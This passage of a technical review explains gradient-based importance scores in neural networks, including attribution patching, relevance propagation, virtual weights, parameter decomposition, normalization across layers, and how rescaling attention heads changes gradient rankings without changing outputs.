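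Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so corrections learned on some prompts can be used on others. These corrections reduced the error by 75% to 79% for average effects on factual questions. They increased it by 52% for names on Qwen2.5-7B, possibly because the researchers had learned them mainly from components with high estimates, whose errors were not typical.

### Relevance rules

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the result as a model with the same forward pass but a different backward pass. RelP takes the same three passes as attribution patching.

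One rule is for normalization layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size. Suppose a layer divides each vector by its length, and patching changes the vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The first entry of the output falls from 1 to 0, but its gradient predicts no change, because making (1, 0) slightly longer or shorter has no effect after rescaling. The rule treats the length as a constant, which gives the right answer here because both vectors have length 1. Kramár and colleagues note that the original and patched activations tend to have similar lengths, even when they point in different directions.

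A second rule uses the usual ratio of output to input for activation functions. A third rule splits the credit equally between two activations that are multiplied together.

Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with actual patching on 100 prompts with names. The table gives the correlations for five of their eight models:

| Model | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: RelP | Feed-forward outputs: attribution patching | Feed-forward outputs: RelP |
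|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP did much better than attribution patching on most feed-forward outputs, where attribution patching was sometimes no better than chance. On attention outputs, attribution patching was accurate for several models, and slightly better than RelP for GPT-2 small. Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the study, was difficult for both methods. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimates have the right size, and RelP requires users to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

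These results may not carry over to other kinds of models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested π0.5, which controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. The correlation between attribution patching and actual patching was 0.089, not significantly different from zero. Attribution patching predicted that changing directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

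Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods, despite such errors, were among the best at locating circuits in language models, along with methods that train a mask to select components.

### Virtual weights

Patching scores describe what happens on particular prompts. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) asked in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) whether one could instead read a model's general rules from its weights. They trained a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights. Its components affect one another by adding to and reading from a shared vector of 256 numbers, the residual stream. A virtual weight is the strength of one unit's effect on another through this vector. For example, with a vector of only two numbers, if one unit adds (2, 1) and another reads with weights (1, 3), the virtual weight is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 =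 5.

The researchers computed about 331 million virtual weights among tokens, positions, possible outputs and 4,096 features that re-express the feed-forward layer. Many of these weights may be accidental. A space of 256 dimensions can hold at most 256 mutually perpendicular directions, so thousands of tokens and features must overlap, and the overlaps create connections that serve no purpose.

For example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse.

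The study measured two properties of each virtual weight. **Helpfulness** is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight. **Effectiveness** is an estimate of how much removal changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists the weight's contributions to the logits, and Var_p is their variance, with each possible next token weighted by its predicted probability. For a virtual weight w that affects only one output, with predicted probability p, this becomes

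½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the unit that the weight comes from. The formula has the same form as ½Fw² for an ordinary weight. If s is 1, a virtual weight of 4 toward a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0008. A virtual weight of 1 toward a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 100 times as high.

A feature that is switched off has a gradient of zero, so gradients would miss a weight that keeps it off. The researchers therefore recalculated each feature's activation without the weight, much as AtP\* recalculates attention.

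Helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every magnitude, so a weight's size is a poor guide to its function. Effectiveness was a better guide. When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "E" came second and "utions" fell far down the list. The most effective weights overall were helpful, and they were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight of the same type. Helpful and harmful weights were still mixed at moderate levels of effectiveness.

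Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, equivalent to an average relative drop of about 1% in the probability of the correct token. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it far more.

Even so, the remaining 15% comes to about 50 million virtual weights, 17 times the number of weights in the original model. A better score might not reduce that number much. In a random sample, 48% of the virtual weights had positive average helpfulness, though keeping the most helpful 2.4% would preserve 90% of the total. Turner and colleagues conclude that progress depends more on finding better units than on a better measure of importance.

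### From gradient attributions to ablations

Parameter decomposition looks for such units by splitting the weights into parts. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from 2025, represents a network's weights as a sum of components and trains them so that each input needs only a few. It uses gradient attributions to estimate which components an input needs. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), also from 2025, tests this by ablation, scaling components down by random amounts and checking whether the output changes.

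*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) gives scalability as SPD's advantage over APD, while Turner and colleagues describe SPD as both more scalable and more robust. Ablation also fits the goal more directly than gradients do. Braun and colleagues call a component unimportant for an input only if all or part of it can be removed, in any combination with other unimportant components, without changing the model's output. Two components that cancel each other both count as important, because removing only one of them changes the output. A gradient taken at the intact network does not measure the effect of such removals, and if it is the gradient of how far the output distribution has moved from the original, it is zero for every component.

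Adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), a method from the company Goodfire, splits each weight matrix into parts, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. A second network predicts how important each part is for the current input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each part by a number between its importance and 1, runs the altered model and compares its output with the original. Only parts with importance below 1 can change, and a part with importance 0 can be removed completely. Training pushes the importance values down while keeping the altered model's output close to the original.

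SPD draws these multipliers at random, but VPD also searches for the combination that does the most damage. Suppose the second network wrongly gives 100 parts an importance of 0, when 50 of them each add 1 to an output and the other 50 each subtract 1. The effects of random removals mostly cancel, typically changing the output by about 3, whereas removing only the 50 parts that add to it changes it by 50.

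Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Previous work had applied SPD to just one layer of GPT-2 small and had not tested it against the most damaging ablations. For a given number of active parts, VPD reproduced the model's output more accurately than transcoders, which imitate a network's layers with simpler functions. The researchers also used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons. VPD uses gradients to train the parts and to find the most damaging ablations, not to score importance.

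## Why importance scores span orders of magnitude and how to compare them

Suppose a network multiplies its input by three weights in a row: 0.01, 1 and 100. For an input of 1, the output is 0.01 × 1 × 100 = 1, and each weight's gradient is the product of the other two:

| Weight | Gradient | Squared gradient | Weight × gradient | Change in output on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | −1 |
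| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | −1 |

The squared gradients span eight orders of magnitude, yet setting any one of the three weights to zero has the same effect. Weight times gradient correctly gives 1 for all three.

A commenter on an online forum drew a harsher conclusion from chains like this one, arguing that derivatives give the worst possible answer. The commenter thought a weight's contribution should obviously be proportional to its size, whereas the gradient is proportional to 1/w and so ranks the weights in reverse.

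That view takes contribution to mean amplification. A weight of 1 passes the signal on unchanged, so a weight of 100 amplifies it and a weight of 0.01 nearly blocks it. Removal instead compares each weight with 0, and by that standard all three contribute equally. The gradient measures the effect of adding the same small amount to each weight. Adding 0.001 to the smallest weight raises the output by 10%, while adding it to the largest raises the output by 0.001%. Each ranking is right for its own question, but it is a mistake to use the gradient to predict the effect of removing a weight.

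### Where the differences come from

Depth has the same effect in real networks, because backpropagation multiplies one slope after another. The slope of a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, is at most 1/4, so ten sigmoids in a row shrink a gradient by a factor of about a million or more unless large weights compensate. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a 12-layer sigmoid network in which the first layer's gradients had an average size of 2.65 × 10⁻¹². Early layers don't always have the smallest gradients, though, and Levin and colleagues found the opposite in ResNet-50.

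Importance scores also depend on the starting weights. Standard initialization draws smaller random weights for wider layers, which keeps the signal at a similar strength throughout the network. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020), pruning by magnitude before training often beat random pruning. But when every layer had the same initial variance, magnitude pruning removed the same fraction of each layer and did no better than random pruning, so its advantage had come entirely from the initialization formula. Equalizing the variance did not affect SNIP, which multiplies each weight by its gradient.

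Weight sharing also affects the scale of importance scores. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so each weight's gradient is a sum over positions. The sum has 50,176 terms in a layer that works on a 224 by 224 grid, and 196 terms in one that works on a 14 by 14 grid. The first sum is 256 times as large as the second if all the terms are equal, and typically about 16 times as large if their signs are random.

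Scores also vary widely within a layer, partly because multiplying many uncertain factors produces a few very large results. If each of ten factors is equally likely to be ½ or 2, their product ranges from about 0.001 to about 1,000, with an average of 9.3 and a median of only 1. *Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* (2024) found that the highest Fisher scores in BERT were concentrated in a small fraction of the weights.

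Squaring the gradients then doubles the number of orders of magnitude they span. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) recorded the weight gradients of a speech-recognition network during training. About 2% of them were between 2⁻³⁴ and 2⁻³², or around 10⁻¹⁰, and another 2% were between 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²³, or around 10⁻⁷. A gradient from the second group is 256 to 2,048 times as large as one from the first, so their squares differ by a factor of about 65,000 to 4 million.

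### Why weights in large layers score low

For weight times gradient, the effect of layer size follows from a conservation law that Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) proved in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. Consider one hidden unit in a ReLU network. It receives activations aₖ through weights wₖ, adds up the products to get z, and outputs ReLU(z). Let R be the network's output, its loss, or any other number computed from the output. The gradient of R with respect to wₖ is aₖ × ∂R/∂z, so the scores of the incoming weights add up to

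Σₖ wₖaₖ × ∂R/∂z = z × ∂R/∂z

Each outgoing weight vᵢ multiplies ReLU(z) and adds the result to the input zᵢ of a later unit. The scores of the outgoing weights therefore add up to

Σᵢ vᵢ × ReLU(z) × ∂R/∂zᵢ = ReLU(z) × ∂R/∂ReLU(z)

The two sums are equal. If the unit is active, ReLU(z) is z, and if it is inactive, both sums are zero.

For example, suppose a unit receives activations of 1 and 2 through weights of 3 and 1, so z = 5. Its outgoing weights are 2 and 4, and R is the sum of their products with z, 10 + 20 = 30. The incoming weights have gradients of 6 and 12, so their scores are 18 and 12, which add up to 30. The outgoing weights both have a gradient of 5, so their scores are 10 and 20, which also add up to 30.

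In a fully connected network without biases, applying this to every unit shows that the scores in each layer add up to the same total, C, so the average score in a layer of N weights is C/N. If one layer has a thousand weights and another has a million, the average score in the second is a thousandth of the average in the first.

The law is exact only for signed scores, so it does not strictly apply to SNIP, which takes absolute values. Biases also account for part of the total, and the law fails with batch normalization because the scores of the weights entering a normalized unit sum to zero. Even so, Tanaka and colleagues found that a layer's average SNIP score was approximately inversely related to its size in VGG-19, with and without batch normalization.

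A low score in a large layer can be accurate, since removing one weight out of a million usually changes the output less than removing one out of a thousand. But a single threshold for the whole network can cause problems when it removes many weights at once. Suppose one layer has 4 weights and the next has 100, and the scores in each layer add up to 1, so they average 0.25 and 0.01. If the scores are close to these averages, keeping the four highest-scoring weights in the network keeps the whole small layer and removes the whole large one, so no signal reaches the output. Keeping two weights from each layer could have left a working path.

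Tanaka and colleagues call this failure "layer collapse". When they pruned networks before training, SNIP removed the largest layer first, and accuracy dropped suddenly once a layer was empty. Magnitude pruning emptied the widest layers first, and random pruning emptied the smallest first.

Their own method, SynFlow, recalculates the scores as it prunes. Once half of the 100 weights in the example are gone, the remaining 50 share the layer's total, so their average score doubles relative to the small layer's. SynFlow also replaces every weight with its absolute value and uses an input of ones, which makes all the scores positive. Emptying a layer then requires removing scores that add up to C, so no layer can become empty if each round removes less than C in total.

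SynFlow, which prunes in 100 rounds, did better than SNIP, magnitude and random pruning across twelve combinations of networks and datasets whenever fewer than about one weight in 30 remained. With more weights left, SNIP was sometimes better. SynFlow's scores use no data, so they cannot identify the weights that matter for a particular dataset. They do provide a safe way to divide the pruning among layers, and later shuffling experiments suggest that the choice of individual weights within a layer adds little.

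### Outliers, group sizes and vanishing squares

A few very large scores can also distort summary statistics. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. For the lists (1, 2, 3, 4, 1000) and (4, 3, 2, 1, 1000), it is 0.99999, although the first four items are in opposite orders. The Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, is 0. Pearson can also understate agreement. Molchanov and colleagues reported that one score on the image classifier VGG-11 had a Spearman correlation of 0.999 with the measured effects of removing filters, but a Pearson correlation of only 0.798. Large scores can dominate averages too, so a layer's average score may mostly reflect a handful of its weights.

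Adding up the scores in a group favors large groups. A 3-by-3 filter has 27 weights if it reads three color channels and 4,608 if it reads 512 channels. If every weight has the same positive score, the second filter's sum is about 171 times as large. *Pruning at a Glance* (2019) prunes by magnitude and divides each filter's total by its number of weights. The sum of signed weight-times-gradient scores is suited to predicting the effect of removing a whole filter, while the average is more useful for removing as many weights as possible for a given amount of damage.

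The same issue affects comparisons between parts of a network. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) summed empirical Fisher scores over the embeddings, the transformer layers and the output head of BERT models. The transformer layers had most of the total in models trained on text, while the embeddings dominated in models trained on DNA. These sums don't show whether a typical embedding weight scores higher than a typical transformer weight.

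Very small scores can round to zero. Many models run in half precision, or FP16, which stores each number in 16 bits and can represent positive numbers only down to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. FP16 can represent a gradient of 0.0001, but its square, 10⁻⁸, rounds to zero. The same happens to the square of any gradient smaller than about 0.00017, so weights with gradients of 0.0001 and 0.000001 both get a Fisher score of exactly 0. In the 12-layer sigmoid network, the first layer's gradients all became zero in FP16 even before squaring.

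The usual remedy during training is loss scaling, which *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes. The program multiplies the loss by a large number S before the backward pass, which makes every gradient S times as large, and divides the gradients by S before updating the weights. Importance scores computed by squaring the scaled gradients therefore contain a factor of S². A constant S does not change the ranking, but modern software adjusts S automatically during training. Scores collected at different steps are comparable only after each is divided by the right S², and that division must use a format with a wider range, or the small squares round to zero again.

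Another solution is to store square roots. *Structure-Aware Numerical Stabilization for Half-Precision Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, 2026) does this for Adam's running average of squared gradients. Li and colleagues used the same average in place of a Fisher score, so any entry rounded to zero in Adam would also give a Fisher score of zero.

### One set of scores, six rankings

Normalization puts scores from different layers or datasets on a common scale. The table shows several kinds of normalization applied to the scores of six invented weights, A to C in one layer and D to F in another. Every normalized column uses the target scores, and only the last also uses the reference scores.

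| Weight | Target score | Reference score | Rank in layer | Divided by layer's highest | Logarithm (base 10) | z-score in layer | Target ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 0.9 |
| B | 600 | 100 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.78 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 300 | 300 | 3 | 0.33 | 2.48 | −1.22 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.41 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.64 | 1 |
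| F | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 3 | 0.06 | −0.30 | −0.77 | 1,000 |

**Raw scores** preserve any difference in scale between the layers. A ranks first, and removing the three lowest-scoring weights would empty the second layer. The difference in scale is informative if the scores estimate the effect of removal, but if they are plain squared gradients, it may be an accident like the one in the three-weight chain.

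**Ranks within a layer** keep only the order of the scores, even though D scores nine times as high as E and A only 1.5 times as high as B. Choosing by rank gives every layer the same quota, whether or not the layers matter equally.

**Dividing by the layer's highest score** keeps the ratios within a layer but discards the layer's overall scale. The result depends on a single weight, so if the second layer had one more weight with a score of 900, D would fall from 1 to 0.01. Min-max normalization subtracts the lowest score before dividing, so C and F would both become 0. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) calls min-max normalization "standardization", a word that usually refers to z-scores.

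A related method divides each score by its layer's total. The scores in a layer with N remaining weights then sum to 1 and average 1/N, the same pattern that the conservation law produces. *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) points out that this normalization makes weights in layers with more remaining weights more likely to be pruned.

**Logarithms** keep the order of all six weights, so a threshold selects the same weights as before. They also reduce the influence of outliers in plots and averages. But zero has no logarithm, so scores that have underflowed to zero need an arbitrary minimum value.

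A weight's **z-score** is its importance score minus the layer's average, divided by the layer's standard deviation. It measures only how far the weight stands out from its own layer. D now ranks above A. Levin and colleagues standardized differently, comparing each filter with its own scores on other images. Z-scores from layers of different sizes are hard to compare, because among n weights no z-score can exceed √(n − 1). D's z-score is close to 1.41, the maximum for a layer of three weights, but an outlier in a layer of a million weights could reach about 1,000.

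**The ratio of target to reference** cancels any factor that the two datasets share, including the scale of the layer. It measures how specific a weight is to the target data, but not how much the weight matters overall. F has by far the highest ratio in the table, despite having the lowest target score, because its reference score is nearly zero. Raising that reference score by 0.0005 would halve the ratio, and rounding it down to zero would make the ratio infinite.

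Adding a small constant to both scores limits the problem. With a constant of 1, F's ratio drops to 1.5, and B ranks first with 5.95. But a constant that hardly affects the first layer is as large as E's score in the second, so it reintroduces the difference in scale that the ratio was meant to remove.

### What happened when researchers compared normalizations

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, tested normalizations against measured effects. They fine-tuned VGG-16 to recognize 200 species of birds, removed each of its 4,224 filters in turn, and recorded how much the loss changed. They then compared this ranking with several scores. The gradient score was the absolute value of a filter's activation times its gradient. The table gives the Spearman correlations over all layers:

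| Normalization within each layer | Activation × gradient | Optimal Brain Damage | Weight magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Divide by the total | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Divide by the root of the summed squares | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Min-max | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The gradient score ranked filters well within layers, with an average correlation of 0.73, and normalization made it work equally well across layers. But Optimal Brain Damage was most accurate when its scores were either unnormalized or divided by their total, and min-max normalization made it worse. On AlexNet, an older image classifier, dividing by the square root of the summed squares reduced the correlation for weight magnitude from 0.67 to 0.44. Normalization can therefore help when differences in scale between layers are unrelated to importance, but it removes useful information when they reflect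 importance.

These rules treat all layers as about equally important, which is a poor assumption for some networks. Molchanov and colleagues later retested their 2016 method and found that its correlation with the measured effects was 0.968 on VGG-11, but only 0.287 on ResNet-101 and 0.472 on DenseNet-201, both of which have skip connections. Their newer, multiplier-based score had a correlation above 0.93 on all three networks without normalization.

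The later study also shows how much information the differences between layers can hold. On VGG-11, a version of the score computed directly from the weights had a correlation of 0.983 over all layers, but an average of only 0.627 within layers. Much of the overall correlation came from correctly identifying which layers mattered, and normalizing each layer would have removed that information.

The best choice can vary even within one network. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) looked for small sets of filter kernels that preserve the response of a single feature. With raw gradient scores, the selected sets contained almost every kernel in the first layer. Min-max normalization reduced this to between 35% and 60% of the first-layer kernels, which preserved some features better and others worse.

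In language models, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, used averaged squared gradients to choose the 1% of weights to protect while a model learned a series of tasks. Their method normalizes the scores in each layer by min-max, ranks all the weights together, and updates the choice every 500 steps. The table gives the average performance over five tasks on a scale from 0 to 10:

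| Choice of protected weights | LLaMA-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, raw scores | 7.68 | 8.21 |
| Fixed, normalized scores | 7.82 | 8.36 |
| Updated, raw scores | 7.83 | 8.35 |
| Updated, normalized scores | 7.98 | 8.57 |

Normalization improved performance by 0.14 to 0.22 points, about as much as updating the choice did. Lin and colleagues also report 7.71 for ranking raw scores across all of LLaMA-3-8B and 7.82 for giving each layer a fixed quota, compared with 7.98 for their full method. Normalization probably accounts for only part of the gap between 7.71 and 7.98, because the version that updated its choice using raw scores reached 7.83.

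One can learn how much to trust each part of a network instead of fixing a rule in advance. Li, Le and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* to find the training examples that most influenced a model's output. In an image generator, gradients from some groups of weights identified these examples much better than gradients from others. The researchers therefore learned a separate multiplier for each group, which improved accuracy on images and text. They had no correct answers to learn from, so they started from the top-ranked examples of an existing method, and the multipliers could reproduce that method's mistakes.

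## How rewriting a network changes its scores but not its outputs

Some differences in scale between weights are arbitrary, because many sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs. For example, the three-weight chain of 0.01, 1 and 100 computes the same function as a chain of 1, 1 and 1, whose gradients are all equal. A change of weights that keeps every output the same is called a reparameterization, and transformers allow a great many.

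### Rescaling an attention head

In an attention head, one weight matrix produces the queries and another produces the keys. The attention scores depend on these matrices only through their product, so multiplying all the query weights by c and dividing all the key weights by c changes no output. Any query biases must also be multiplied by c, and any key biases divided by c.

Rewriting the weights changes their gradients. Suppose a head has one query weight of 2 and one key weight of 3, and both inputs are 1, so the score is 6. The gradient of the score is 3 for the query weight and 2 for the key weight. If we multiply the query weight by c = 10 and divide the key weight by c, the weights become 20 and 0.3. The score is still 6, but its gradients are now 0.3 and 20. The loss depends on these weights only through the score, so its gradient is also divided by c for the query weight and multiplied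 by c for the key weight.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists the pairs of matrices in a transformer that allow this:

| Multiply by c | Divide by c | Same outputs? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query weights | Key weights | Yes | Only their product matters |
| Value weights | Output weights | Yes | Only their product matters |
| Weights into ReLU units | Weights out of them | Yes | ReLU(cx) = c × ReLU(x) if c is positive |
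| Weights into GELU units | Weights out of them | No | GELU(1) is 0.84, but GELU(2) is 1.95 |
| "Up" weights of a SwiGLU layer | "Down" weights | Yes | The layer is linear in the "up" values |

GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, and SwiGLU is a gated layer common in recent language models. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key, so all the heads in a group must use the same c.

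Rewriting a network without changing its outputs should also leave its input gradients, and so its saliency maps, unchanged. Kim checked this on 32 photographs by rescaling attention heads throughout an image transformer. For every photograph, the input gradients before and after rescaling had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99998.

The same symmetry had already complicated a debate about flat minima. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and many researchers believed that networks at flat minima do better on new data. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions. For example, the loss ½(ab − 1)² has a minimum at a = b = 1, where the curvature in the steepest direction is 2. At a = 10 and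 b = 0.1, ab is still 1, but that curvature is about 100.

*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fixed this for cases where whole layers are rescaled by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights, much as Optimal Brain Damage had done for single weights in 1989. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both sharp and flat models can generalize perfectly in artificial tasks.

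### Any ranking of heads is possible

Kim proved that rescaling can put the heads in any order when the score is the length of a head's gradient. Let a be the squared length of a head's query gradient and b that of its key gradient. After rescaling by c, the squared score of the head is

S² = a/c² + bc²

The head's score has a minimum of 2√(ab) and grows without limit as c becomes very large or very small, so choosing c can give the head any score above that minimum. To rank the heads in a chosen order, one can pick a number higher than every head's minimum and set the scores just above it in that order.

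Suppose the first head has a = 16 and b = 1, and the second has a = b = 1. Their squared scores are 17 and 2. Rescaling the second head by c = 5 raises its squared score to 1/25 + 25 = 25.04, so it now ranks first.

The theorem requires that the loss is differentiable, that each head's c can be set to any positive value independently of the others, and that both gradients of every head are nonzero. With grouped-query attention, it applies to groups rather than single heads. Kim applied the construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and exactly reversed the ranking of its 12 heads using factors from 0.159 to 4.53. No prediction changed, and the class scores changed by less than 0.00001.

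Michel and colleagues (2019), whose work on pruning heads Kim cites, used a different score, the derivative with respect to a multiplier on the head's output. Rescaling inside the head does not change that derivative, so the theorem is an objection only to scores that rescaling can change, not to gradient-based pruning as a whole.

### Rescaling trained models

Kim then tested how much rescaling changes gradient rankings in trained models. In 66 tests on classifiers from the BERT family, Kim rescaled the heads of one layer by factors between 0.125 and 10, confirmed that no predicted label had changed, and compared the rankings from before and after. The median overlap between the two sets of top three heads was one third. Two unrelated rankings of 12 heads would share a quarter of their top three on average, so rescaling preserved little of the original ranking. The median was also one third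 for an image transformer and for two sizes of GPT-2.

Rescaling also affected a method for training on private data that shortens any example's gradient if it exceeds a threshold length. In the median test, rescaling moved 20.8% of the examples across the threshold, mostly by changing the overall scale of the gradients. In a larger set of tests on DistilBERT, the ranking of the examples by gradient length hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998 under the strongest rescaling), but 19% of them still crossed the threshold.

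To prune a model, Kim ranked all 144 of its heads together and removed the lowest-scoring 15%, or 22 heads. The original and rescaled versions differed most after pruning in ELECTRA, a relative of BERT that classified the sentiment of movie-review sentences. Before pruning, both versions made identical predictions, with 95.18% accuracy, and 18 of the 22 heads removed were the same in both. After pruning, one version had an accuracy of 50.92%, close to guessing, and the other 94.84%.

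Pruning by the ranking from the original weights gave the bad result and removed every head in the last layer, while the ranking from the rescaled weights happened to keep two of them. The original ranking was already a poor guide to which heads the model could do without, so rescaling did not spoil a good ranking in this case.

A test on the image transformer gave the opposite result. Here Kim removed the highest-scoring 15% of heads, so a larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking. Accuracy fell from 98.51% to 15.75% with the ranking from the original weights, but only to 89.62% with the ranking from the rescaled weights. The original gradients had identified important heads that ranked lower after rescaling.

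### How far ordinary use is exposed

Factors of 0.125 and 10 are a stress test. With milder factors, between 0.5 and 2, the average top-three overlap on DistilBERT was 0.79, compared with 0.51 for the strong ones. The table shows the effect of mild rescaling of value and output weights on RoBERTa, another relative of BERT. The Jaccard index compares the two sets of removed heads, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between the two pruned models, in percentage points:

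| Task | Lowest 15% removed: Jaccard | Gap | Highest 15% removed: Jaccard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 0.833 | 0.46 | 0.375 | 0.57 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.760 | 0.40 | 0.419 | 18.47 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.630 | 17.89 | 0.333 | 7.35 |

The choice of heads changed in every case, but the accuracy often did not.

Even the mild factors create more imbalance than many published models have. Kim measured the paired matrices in eight public checkpoints, seven for text and one for images. The larger matrix was at most 1.19 times the size of the smaller for queries and keys, and at most 1.43 times for values and outputs. Rescaling by c changes this ratio by c², so a factor of 2 gives a balanced pair a ratio of 4. Kim concludes that the variation found in ordinary checkpoints is enough to change decisions, but the mild tests do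 not establish that.

When Kim fine-tuned DistilBERT for three passes through a dataset, the summary figures for imbalance stayed the same to three decimal places. A conservation law that Kim cites from Du, Hu and Lee (2018) may partly explain this. If training takes infinitely small gradient steps, the difference between the squared sizes of two paired matrices stays constant, so a pair that starts small and balanced remains close to balance.

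Long pretraining can make the query and key matrices drift apart in size. Kim found that they differed by a factor of up to about 6 in the deep layers of Pythia-410M. Multiplying one matrix of a balanced pair by 2.4 and dividing the other by 2.4 would create the same imbalance, and 2.4 is a larger factor than the mild tests used.

Engineers also rescale weights deliberately when they compress a model. Kim names three such steps:

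- Data-free quantization, which prepares a network to store its weights with fewer bits, evens out the ranges of the weights in neighboring layers (Nagel and colleagues, 2019).
- SmoothQuant moves scale from a language model's activations into its weights, which makes the activations easier to store with few bits (Xiao and colleagues, 2023).
- SliceGPT rotates the model's internal vectors before deleting rows and columns of its matrices (Ashkboos and colleagues, 2024).

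In all of these methods, the rewriting itself leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but ranking heads by raw gradient may give a different list afterward than before. The risk is much lower with an untouched checkpoint that is close to balance, especially if everyone scores the same file.

Rescaling also changes later training. Kim rescaled the matrices of a partly trained language model with 124 million weights, which hardly changed its loss, and then resumed training. The final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 24.62, compared with 20.84 without the rescaling. When Kim rebalanced the matrices at the restart and regularly afterwards, the final perplexity was 20.85. A method such as SalUn, which uses gradients to choose which weights to retrain, may therefore choose different weights in two equivalent networks and also train them differently.

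### Remedies

Kim tested three ways to make the choice of heads independent of scale. All three gave a top-three overlap of 1 in all 66 tests.

**Ablation** means removing a head and measuring how much the outputs change. The result is the same for every rescaled version of the network, because removing the whole head is the same intervention in each. Ablation takes one extra forward pass per head.

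**Balancing** rescales the two matrices in each pair to the same size before computing the gradients. If the query matrix has size 8 and the key matrix size 2, halving the first and doubling the second gives both size 4. Every rescaled version of a pair gives the same balanced pair. Balancing requires no additional gradients.

A **norm product** is the norm of a matrix times the norm of its gradient. Rescaling multiplies the matrix's norm by c and divides the gradient's norm by c, so the product stays the same. Computing it takes only the usual backward pass.

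Kim also derived a score that accounts for more general rewriting than rescaling. It measures how fast the loss changes with the product of the two matrices, counting only changes to the product that altering the matrices could produce. For a single query weight q and key weight k, this is the derivative of the loss with respect to qk. In the earlier example, if the loss changes with the attention score at a rate of Z, the query gradient is 3Z, and dividing it by the key weight of 3 gives Z. After rescaling, the query gradient is 0.3Z and the key weight is 0.3, so the result is still Z. For full matrices, computing the score takes only the two ordinary gradients and some small matrix calculations. The result is a single number for the pair of matrices, without separate scores for individual weights.

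Kim warns that even when balancing makes two versions of a model select the same heads, removing those heads can still harm accuracy. In one test, 28 heads were removed from RoBERTa over four rounds of pruning. The original and rescaled versions ended with accuracies of 89.22% and 89.95%, while both balanced versions ended at 88.24%. A rule that always removed the first three heads in a layer would also pass the rescaling test perfectly, whether or not those heads mattered.

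### Which weight scores survive rescaling

The effect on other scores follows from the chain rule. If rescaling multiplies a weight w by c, its gradient g becomes g/c, and both its curvature h and its Fisher score F shrink by a factor of c²:

| Score | After multiplying the weight by c |
|---|---|
| Magnitude, \|w\| | Multiplied by c |
| Gradient magnitude, \|g\| | Divided by c |
| Fisher score, F | Divided by c² |
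| Weight times gradient, wg | Unchanged |
| ½hw² and ½Fw² | Unchanged |
| Target F minus reference F | Divided by c² |
| Target F divided by reference F | Unchanged |

When the rewrite multiplies a weight w by c, it divides the gradient g by c, so weight times gradient doesn't change, because (cw) × (g/c) = wg. This also follows from the logarithmic form that Datta and colleagues gave the score, since multiplying w by c adds a constant to log|w|, which doesn't affect the slope with respect to log|w|.

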